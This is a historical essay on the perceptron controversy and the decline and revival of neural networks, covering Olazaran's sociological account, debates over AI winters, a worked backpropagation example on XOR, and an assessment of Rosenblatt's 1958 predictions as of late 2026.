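Olazaran's thesis draws on interviews with Widrow, Rosen, Nilsson, Minsky, Yovits and others, most of them conducted about twenty-five years after the events. He assumes that scientists can always interpret evidence in more than one way, which sociologists call interpretative flexibility. A controversy ends when one side has gathered enough allies, such as funders, machines and respected colleagues, to make it too hard for the other side to keep arguing.

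H. D. Block answered the theorems on parity and connectedness in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* by pointing out that people can't judge either property at a glance. He asked whether anyone could see if a newspaper photograph had an odd number of dots. Since Rosenblatt was modelling human perception, a machine with the same weakness might even be a success. Block also wrote that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" on the way to more complicated networks for the final structure.

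Widrow criticized the book more harshly, saying it had defined the perceptron "sufficiently narrowly so that they could prove that it couldn't do anything". He said his own group had been working with much more sophisticated networks, but those were the networks he had failed to train.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the theorems then became the basis of an "official history" in which Minsky and Papert had proved that progress with neural networks was impossible. Specialists knew that the proofs covered only certain machines. Olazaran borrows the term from the sociologist Trevor Pinch, who noticed that scientists treat a disputed result as open while they are working on it and as settled once they leave it to others. Olazaran attributes the official history to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy.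 In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach, although Rosenblatt had spent more than a decade developing one.

Olazaran's account of how people came to read the book is convincing, but he goes too far when he insists that technical superiority is only ever a result of a controversy's end and never a cause of it. Researchers could dispute what the theorems meant for research, but not the theorems themselves or the fact that three separate groups had failed to train a second layer efficiently.

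### Results, machines and power

That failure is the best explanation for the departures before 1969, because Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson all mention it and none of them was arguing for a theory of controversies. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because symbolic AI had also fallen short of its promises by then and ARPA kept funding it.

The lack of a method for training more than one layer held the field back more than hardware did. Yovits said that even with more money Rosenblatt could not have built what he wanted, because the components did not exist, and that a large machine would have been pointless. But a larger machine with one trainable layer would have had the same limits as the Mark I, and a better training method did not require a large machine. Papert describes a tiny network from the 1980s that learned XOR after 2,232 presentations of its four patterns. That takes roughly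 a few hundred thousand operations, which an IBM 704 could have finished in minutes.

Computers were scarce, and symbolic AI researchers had better access to them. Olazaran's claim that those at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford "monopolised" the machines is too strong, because Rosenblatt's group ran simulations on IBM 704s for years. He argues more convincingly that digital computers suited symbolic programs, which take one step after another, much better than networks of units meant to work all at once. Digital computers also improved quickly, while no industry was developing the motors, plating baths and magnetic cores used in neural network machines.

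Institutional power explains the 1970s better than the 1960s. By the time Block published his reply, SRI and Widrow had left the field and Rosenblatt was nearly out of money. A student who wanted to work on neural networks had few laboratories to go to. Stephen Grossberg, a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert towards his work. He is hardly a neutral witness, but he worked at the same institution as they did.

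Rosenblatt's reputation also stopped matching his measured results. *Kernelled Connections* quotes Jack Cowan, himself a neural network researcher, as saying that Rosenblatt was "all wrong" to claim that his early perceptron could tell a circle from a triangle. Rosenblatt's simulations had separated squares from circles almost perfectly, but the Mark I hardware did much worse with such shapes, so Cowan may have been thinking of the Mark I.

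### Shakespeare and office politics

Exaggeration alone does not explain the decline of neural network research, because symbolic AI researchers also exaggerated and their field did not decline in the same way. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations within "much less than 25 years", but they still could not do so by 1985.

A decade after Simon's forecast, Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine on Shakey, a robot that could push a block from one room to another. He quoted Minsky as expecting a machine, in three to eight years, that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". According to the quotation, the machine would then teach itself, reach the level of genius in a few months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Darrach also cited unnamed scientists who predicted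 that diplomats would defer to computers that simulated the whole Soviet state.

Minsky denied saying the words, and the SRI researchers attacked the article. Rosen remembered some good material among "a lot of rubbish", and added cheerfully that the article had brought the group a lot of notoriety. Olazaran suspects that it also helped them get funding. If so, the benefit did not last, because ARPA cut the robot's funding later in the decade.

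The episode closely resembles that of July 1958, and in both cases the researcher later complained about the press. Rosenblatt's critics cited his publicity against him for decades, while the *Life* article did little harm to Minsky's standing. Minsky, unlike Rosenblatt, was still running a large laboratory, which probably mattered more than what either man had said.

### Was there a first AI winter?

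Popular histories usually place the first AI winter, a period when funding and interest fell sharply, between 1974 and 1980. They often start their account with a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill found little to justify AI's grander ambitions, British support collapsed, and sponsors elsewhere supposedly began to examine the field more critically.

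Haigh disputes nearly all of this except the report's existence. The council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. American money tightened for a separate reason, which was that Congress in 1973 barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military use. Meanwhile the field as a whole was growing:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
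| Members of SIGART, the main American society for AI | 1,241 in 1973 | 3,500 in mid-1978 |
| People at the field's meetings | 10 pioneers at Dartmouth College in 1956 | Nearly 1,000 registered at the 1977 international conference |

SIGART's parent society, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the growing number of people working with computers does not fully explain the rise in SIGART's membership. By 1978, one in eleven of the association's members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English books during the supposed winter, after its growth paused in the mid-1960s, a period most histories treat as a golden age.

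Membership measures interest, not funding, and a society can triple in size while the best-funded laboratories lose their grants. Haigh accepts this, and in an interview for the podcast network TWiT he described a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. People from those places wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, so their hard times came to be seen as the whole field's. In his next column, he places the real winter after the collapse of a boom in the 1980s.

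These figures do not cover neural networks, and the usual story confuses the decline of neural network research with the later cuts to AI funding. *Kernelled Connections* describes the winter first as an absence of AI research and elsewhere as an absence of neural network research. The second description is more accurate, though still exaggerated. Neural networks declined in the mid-1960s, while ARPA was funding symbolic AI generously. The cuts of 1973 and 1974 came almost a decade later and fell on symbolic AI, which had become the dominant approach. Lighthill endorsed computer models of the brain, so long as they stayed close to psychology and neurobiology. He objected to combining them with automation in a general science of intelligent machines.

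### The work that continued

Much of the neural network research of the 1970s stayed close to the brain sciences, and more of it took place in Europe and Japan than before. Christoph von der Malsburg showed in 1973 how connections could organise themselves into orderly maps like those in the visual cortex. Teuvo Kohonen, in Finland, studied memories that retrieve a whole pattern from a part of it, and in 1982 published a method for forming such maps from unlabelled examples. Grossberg worked on networks that form their own categories. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima built the cognitron in 1975 and the neocognitron in 1980. The neocognitron's successive layers let it recognise a figure that had moved, which the elementary perceptron had failed to do.

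In his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, Paul Werbos explained how to work backwards from a system's final error to find how each quantity inside the system affected that error. The thesis attracted little attention. In the early 1980s, he published the method's application to neural networks.

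## 1986 to 2026: the revival and the story of hype cycles

Rosenblatt and Widrow had failed to train inner layers efficiently, partly because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output of an all-or-none unit unchanged, which makes it hard to tell whether the change helps. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) used units whose output rises smoothly and worked out how to pass the error back through them. Most readers learned of this method, backpropagation, in 1986 from a chapter in the book *Parallel Distributed Processing* and a short paper in *Nature*. The Office of Naval Research, which had funded the perceptron, also funded part of this work.

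Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that David Parker had independently derived a rule similar to backpropagation and that Yann LeCun had studied a roughly similar one. Amari and Werbos had developed similar ideas even earlier. Rumelhart's group contributed by showing what hidden units, the units between input and output, learn to detect. In their *Nature* paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote that the ability to create useful new features distinguishes backpropagation from the perceptron's learning rule.

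Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, which is a threshold with its sign reversed. From the total, s, it computes the output

o = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

This is 0.5 when s is 0, and approaches 1 or 0 as s becomes strongly positive or negative. The slope of the curve is o(1 − o), so a unit near 0.5 responds most to a small change in its input. One training step works like this:

1. Present a pattern and compute every unit's output, layer by layer.
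2. Give the output unit an error signal, δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o), where t is the correct answer.
3. Give each hidden unit an error signal too. Multiply the δ of each unit it feeds by the connecting weight, add the results, and multiply by the hidden unit's own slope.
4. Change each weight by η × (δ of the receiving unit) × (output of the sending unit), where η sets the size of the step.

Step 3 solves the credit assignment problem. A hidden unit's outgoing weight measures how much the unit contributed to the answer, and in which direction, so it also measures the unit's share of the error. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one.

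### One step, and then 558 sweeps

Suppose a network learning XOR receives the pattern (1, 0), whose correct output is 1. Hidden unit A has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. Hidden unit B has weights −1 and 1 and a bias of 1. The output unit has a weight of 2 on A, a weight of −2 on B, and no bias. Every unit's sum is zero, so every output is 0.5 and every slope is 0.25.

| Unit | Error signal |
|---|---|
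| Output | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| A | 0.25 × 0.125 × 2 = 0.0625 |
| B | 0.25 × 0.125 × (−2) = −0.0625 |

With η = 1, both weights into the output unit rise by 0.0625 and its bias rises by 0.125. A's weight on the first input and A's bias rise by 0.0625, while B's corresponding weight and bias fall by the same amount. The weights on the second input don't change because that input is off. The network's output rises from 0.5 to 0.577. Training only the last layer, as in an elementary perceptron, would have raised it to 0.547.

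Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times. One of them had a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, and took 558 sweeps through the four patterns. Its final weights give these values:

| Input | Hidden unit | Output | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0 |

The hidden unit had learned to detect "neither input is on", though nobody had programmed it to do so. Only two runs got stuck, both with an output of 0.5 for two of the patterns and no small change to the weights that reduced the error. Rumelhart and colleagues started with small random weights because equal ones would also have prevented learning, as in Rosenblatt's example from the 1960s.

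They also trained networks on parity with up to eight inputs. A network with four inputs and four hidden units learned the task after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. Its hidden units had learned to count the inputs that were off, and their weights on the output alternated in sign. Backpropagation had found a mirror image of the parity network that Minsky and Papert designed by hand and published in the 1960s.

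These experiments say nothing about generalisation, because the networks trained on every pattern there was.

### The reply of 1988

In the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert answered that success on small problems doesn't show that a method will work on problems of a useful size. They denied that there had been a revolution in connectionism, as the neural network approach was usually called, because they saw little change in the field's basic concepts.

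Papert made the same point with the XOR network, which took 558 sweeps through the four input patterns, or 2,232 presentations, to learn the task. He asked whether one should be more impressed that it learned or that it learned so slowly. He wanted a theory of tasks that would explain the number. He also pointed out that machines built to imitate conditioned reflexes had needed far fewer repetitions.

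Mirror symmetry, another task that Rumelhart and colleagues used, illustrates the danger. Two hidden units are enough for six inputs if each has weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 on one half of the pattern and their negatives in mirrored positions on the other half. The weighted sum is zero only when the halves match. One unit detects positive sums and the other detects negative sums, so the pattern is symmetrical if neither is active. But with this wiring, each further pair of inputs doubles the largest weight. On a retina of 400 points, it would be 2¹⁹⁹ times the smallest. A larger network with separate detectors for each pair of points doesn't need such large weights, so in this case adding units solves the problem.

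The XOR experiments had already given a hint of this. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, found that a network with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations on average, and one with 32 needed about 120.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the symbolic approach, raised another objection in 1988. They argued that anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary, and that networks that work by association could not explain why. Rosenblatt himself had similar doubts in 1958 about the perceptron's ability to handle relations.

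### What happened when networks grew

The most famous test came in 2012, in a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million labelled pictures for training. *La revanche des neurones* ("The revenge of the neurons"), by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), quotes a French vision researcher's memory of the conference where Alex Krizhevsky, Hinton's student, presented the result. The researcher recalled error rates of about 27 per cent for the best rivals and 17 per cent for Krizhevsky; the published figures are 26.2 and 15.3. Somebody asked whether the network would still work if the picture moved. By this account, Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, and LeCun stood up at the back of the room to answer it.

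It was the right question, since the elementary perceptron had failed when a picture was moved. LeCun's answer was convolution, in which a network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so a detector learned in one corner works everywhere. Widrow's old complaint about random wiring holds up well here, because designers build this property in, as Fukushima had done in the neocognitron, and the network doesn't have to discover it.

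LeCun is supposed to have said that these models were exactly the same as the ones he had invented in the 1980s. The principle was nearly the same, but the changes mattered. The slope of the 1986 unit is never more than 0.25, so ten such layers can shrink an error signal to less than a millionth of its size, unless large weights make up for it. The 2012 network used units that output zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one, so their slope is 1 whenever they are active. It also ran on graphics processors and was trained on far more examples than anyone had collected in the 1980s.

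Minsky and Papert's doubts about scaling turned out to be wrong for pictures, speech and text, where networks have grown to billions of weights and kept improving. Language models also routinely distinguish "Mary loves Paul" from "Paul loves Mary", which answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about what networks can do, but not their claim about how people think.

Adding units doesn't help much with learning parity, however. Suppose a network must learn whether an odd number of points is lit within some unknown part of a 400-point retina. The labels for any two candidate parts agree on exactly half of all possible pictures, so the average gradient is almost the same whichever part is correct. A language model can get around this by counting step by step or writing a program, but then it is working serially, as Minsky and Papert had recommended for connectedness.

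### From failure to forerunner

Accounts of the 1950s changed with the field's fortunes. In McCorduck's 1979 history, the perceptron is mainly an irritation. Dobson and Mosteirin cite her story about Leon Harmon, who had worked on John von Neumann's computer at Princeton. Years later, Harmon was still seething at having found a perceptron beside it in the Smithsonian. By 1988 the connectionists had a version with a happy ending, in which a few believers kept the work alive until better methods arrived. Papert retold that version with some annoyance.

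Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the rivalry between connectionist and symbolic AI. In February 2018 they collected 106,278 connectionist publications from the Web of Science, using search terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 symbolic ones, using terms such as "expert system" and "Lisp". They compared the number of works cited in each set for the years 1935 to 2005. Connectionism led in the early years, the symbolic approach led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionism was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

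The turn in the mid-1960s matches the dates when the laboratories changed direction, and it comes before *Perceptrons*. The early lead is weaker evidence. Hardly any of the connectionist search terms existed in the 1940s, so the lead probably reflects which old papers later authors chose to cite, and the chart partly records how they retold the history. The search terms also leave out "Adaline" and "threshold logic", which may understate connectionist work in the 1960s. In their narrative, Cardon and colleagues repeat the claim that Minsky and Papert showed neural networks to be incapable of XOR.

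In 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks. In its popular account of the prize, the academy attributes the earlier loss of confidence in neural networks to discouraging theoretical results at the end of the 1960s. This repeats Olazaran's "official history", but those results came a few years too late to explain why Widrow and SRI left the field.

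Dobson and Mosteirin's 2025 book goes furthest in restoring Rosenblatt's reputation. They describe the networks behind today's chatbots as directly descended from the perceptron and "at their core the same technologies", and they think his politics, his sexuality and his link to an unfashionable approach affected how people remembered him. The networks do descend from the perceptron, but "the same" is too strong, because a perceptron with one trainable layer cannot create new features, and later networks were useful because they could. Dobson and Mosteirin also write that Rumelhart and colleagues rediscovered Rosenblatt's "back-propagating error correction" and made it practical, which understates how much his random procedure differed from theirs.

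Other recent works repeat the old mistakes. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) credits McCulloch and Pitts with the perceptron. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, correctly says that the early model neuron had the main features of a modern unit. But it attributes the loss of interest to a result about XOR and says a later proof showed that multilayer networks can learn the function, although Madaline could already learn it in the 1960s.

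### The predictions of 1958 in late 2026

| Prediction | Late 2026 | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise people and name them | Met | Convolutional networks matched people on a standard test of face photographs in about 2014 |
| Read print and handwriting | Met | Print by the 1970s, without neural networks; handwritten digits by convolutional networks in the 1990s |
| Write | Met | Large language models, familiar to the public since ChatGPT in November 2022 |
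| Talk and respond to speech | Met | Deep networks, mostly since 2010 |
| Translate speech instantly | Met for major languages, with a short delay and some errors | Neural translation, in wide use since 2016 |
| Walk | Met | Hand-designed control first, in the 1970s; networks trained in simulation since about 2019 |
| Explore other planets | Partly met | Rovers have steered around obstacles on Mars since 1997, but people choose the goals |
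| Reproduce itself | Not met | No machine builds a complete copy of itself without people |
| Be conscious of its existence | Unknown | No agreed test exists |

Most of the list has come true, about half a century later than the newspapers led people to expect. The "one difficult step" to translating speech took nearly sixty years. Walking machines came early, and the first ones did not use neural networks.

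The last two rows need care. A program can copy its own files to another computer, but Rosenblatt meant machines that build machines on an assembly line. A language model can write that it exists, but this is poor evidence either way, because the model learned from text by people who say the same of themselves.

The systems that met the predictions about faces, language and translation keep Rosenblatt's central idea, that a machine can set its weights from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They still compute weighted sums, but they have dropped the all-or-none units, the random fixed wiring and the limit of one trainable layer. Language models also use attention, which lets the influence of one word on another depend on what the words are, something a fixed weight could not do.

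Rosenblatt also wanted machines that learn without a teacher. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next word of existing text, which nobody has to label, but people wrote nearly all of that text and also guide the later training. His theory implied that nobody could reliably recover the training pictures from a trained perceptron, yet researchers have extracted whole passages and recognisable pictures from large networks. He had also hoped for an alternative to the digital computer, but almost all neural networks still run on one.

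### Does AI move in cycles?

The claim that AI alternates between hype and winter explains little without a mechanism. The usual one is that researchers promise too much, the promises attract money, the results disappoint, and sponsors cut their support. Some versions also include a length for the cycle. In 1987, Tomaso Poggio of MIT joked that a virus infects brain scientists every twenty years, with outbreaks of Gestalt psychology in the 1920s, cybernetics in the 1940s, perceptrons in the 1960s and connectionism in the 1980s. He thought there was a good chance that neural networks would "go the way of perceptrons" once the hype was over.

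The mechanism fits some episodes better than others:

| Episode | Money | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, 1958 to the mid-1960s | Small by ARPA's standards | Researchers left when they couldn't train more layers and funds ran short |
| Symbolic AI, 1960s to 1974 | Large | Cuts at leading laboratories, partly for reasons unrelated to results, while the field grew |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Large, much of it from companies | A commercial collapse |
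| Neural networks after 1986 | Growing | Less prestige in the 1990s, but a lead in citations from the middle of the decade |

Only expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, follow all four steps closely. Haigh denies that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s and places the real one after the expert systems boom. He argues that people mistook the troubles of a few laboratories for those of the whole field. Cardon and colleagues cite a figure from the sociologist James Fleck that supports this point. Between 1964 and 1974, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of what ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research.

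The backpropagation papers came 28 years after the perceptron's press demonstration, and the 2012 competition followed 26 years later. Two intervals are weak evidence of a regular cycle, and the dates depend on which events one counts. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) argues that the standard histories leave out a whole wave of AI, the attempt to make the web readable by software agents.

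The same paper explains the best-known picture of such waves, the hype cycle that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. The cycle is the sum of two curves, a bell-shaped one for expectations and an S-shaped one for the maturity of the technology. The sum can rise to a peak, fall into a trough and climb to a plateau, but this shape comes from the choice of curves. The model doesn't explain why funding should fall at a particular time, and it doesn't fit a technology that fails for good. The paper also places several summers and winters on one normalised scale, which makes them easier to compare but hides how much they differed in size.

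*The Mathematics of AI Winters* proposes another mechanism, in which proved limits leave a field vulnerable to a winter. It calls such limits necessary but not sufficient. Even so, they can't explain the timing, because a single threshold unit was as unable to compute XOR in 1958, when funding was arriving, as it was in 1965, when people were leaving the field.

The perceptron's history is probably weak evidence about whether there is an AI bubble today, though both sides often cite it. Sceptics can point to the promises made in 1958, and optimists can point out that most of them came true.

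Neither observation helps predict when a bubble will burst. That happens when investors stop believing that future income will cover what they have paid, and the perceptron had no investors and hardly any customers. Its history does show that a technology can be oversold and still be sound in principle, and that its promoters may not live to see it work.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes two AI winters followed by "the current AI summer that we are still enjoying". It traces that summer to achievements of the 1990s, including deep learning and IBM's Watson, although Watson won its quiz match in 2011 and deep learning's breakthrough in vision came in 2012. Léon Bottou took a more useful approach in his 2015 talk *Perceptrons Revisited*. He returned to Minsky and Papert's book for insight into the "extinction cycles" of cybernetics and machine learning,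 and asked what that meant for deep learning.

Minsky and Papert were more forgiving of exaggeration than their book's reputation suggests. They dismissed most writing on perceptrons as having no scientific value. But they also thought that cybernetics had been right to begin with some romanticism, and that the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims had on balance been much more in the wrong than the enthusiasts.
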